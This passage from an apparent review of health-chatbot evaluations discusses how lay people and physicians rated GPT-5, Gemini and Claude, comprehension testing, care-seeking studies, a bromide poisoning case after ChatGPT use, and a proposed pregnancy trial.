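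In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, lay people rated the models similarly only for trust. Their ratings for clear steps differed by 0.71 points between GPT-5 and Gemini, more than the physicians' ratings for accuracy did (0.54), and they found Gemini's answers easier to understand than GPT-5's. Afolabi and colleagues nevertheless write that lay people hardly distinguished between the models, while physicians clearly did.

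The small differences in trust are still a concern, because trust probably affects whether someone follows the advice. For Gemini, answers that physicians considered more accurate also tended to get higher trust ratings from lay people (correlation of 0.47). GPT-5 and Claude showed almost no relationship (0.03 and 0.12).

The higher physicians rated GPT-5's answers for accuracy or completeness, the less clear lay people tended to find them, with correlations of −0.37 and −0.38. This is probably because fuller answers contain more to take in.

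This finding is uncertain because the correlation of −0.37 is based on 30 answers, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.64 to just below zero. Neither of the other models showed the same pattern. The paper reports 45 correlations of this kind. Eight were statistically significant, and about two would be expected to be significant by chance alone.

The lay raters were also an unusual group. Their average age was about 25, and all were university students or graduates. People who read less well might have found the fuller answers even harder. The prompt asked for concise answers, and the researchers limited the length of Claude's, so the completeness scores don't show how complete these models' answers normally are.

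An earlier study, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), tested more directly whether people notice errors. Participants couldn't reliably tell a model's answers from doctors' answers, and they rated even the model's low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'.

The 2024 result may overstate how far people trust wrong answers in everyday use, because its participants did not know who had written each answer. People who open ChatGPT know that a machine is answering, which may make them more careful. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* describes experiments in which people were less willing to follow advice from a chatbot than from a physician.

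### Testing what readers understand

A comprehension test measures what readers learned from a text, whereas a rating of "easy to understand" records how they feel about it. The trials of simplified health texts and hospital reports used comprehension tests, and *ReLay* (2026) uses them for summaries of medical research. Participants with no medical training read the summaries and answered questions by selecting every correct statement, which makes it harder to score well by guessing.

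The same method would work for chatbot answers. People could read a reply about headaches in pregnancy, then select the symptoms that mean they should call the maternity unit that day. Researchers could measure recall by asking again a week later, without the text. Recall matters for warning signs because a woman may read about them at 28 weeks and need to recognise them at 34.

Researchers also have to decide whether everyone should read the same answer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested how warnings about AI errors affect trust and confidence in decisions. Participants pressed "Send" on a question the researchers had written, and a prepared answer appeared. Because the answers didn't vary, the warnings could be compared fairly. But this design leaves out the stage at which people describe their symptoms, where much of the information was lost in the UK trial.

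### What people do afterwards

*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that evidence on using chatbots to decide whether to seek care rested largely on what people said they would do, rather than what they did. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* draws on 116,890 sessions with a public symptom checker in 2025, but it too records the care that users intended to seek. Users also chose between a questionnaire and a chatbot, so any difference between the two groups could come from the kind of person who prefers each.

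Diary studies come closer to recording how people use chatbots in daily life. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) followed 25 patients for four weeks while they used chatbots during real illnesses. The patients used them to prepare for appointments, make sense of what doctors had told them, question treatment decisions and find comfort. A test with one question and one answer covers little of this use. The study did not check whether the chatbots' advice was right.

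Harm is especially hard to study because it rarely leaves a record. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, describe a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet. He replaced table salt with sodium bromide and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned that he had used ChatGPT only after days of treatment and never saw the conversation, so they couldn't establish what it had told him. DeVerna and colleagues want users to have a right to their own health conversations, and they want a harm-reporting system like the one for medicines.

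### Pregnant women as users

None of these results can be assumed to apply to pregnancy. Tan and colleagues excluded pregnant women, and none of the ten conditions in the UK trial is specific to pregnancy. The pilot of the Indian maternal health assistant counted users' messages but did not test what the users had learned.

Incomplete messages were common in the UK trial and may be a bigger problem in pregnancy, where the right advice often depends on how many weeks pregnant someone is.

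Researchers could adapt the UK trial without putting anyone at risk. Healthy pregnant women would read a scenario about a headache at 32 weeks, then use either a current chatbot or the information their maternity service already provides. The main result would be the share who decide to call the maternity unit that day. If 60% would call after using the usual information, a trial with about 350 women in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% among those using the chatbot.
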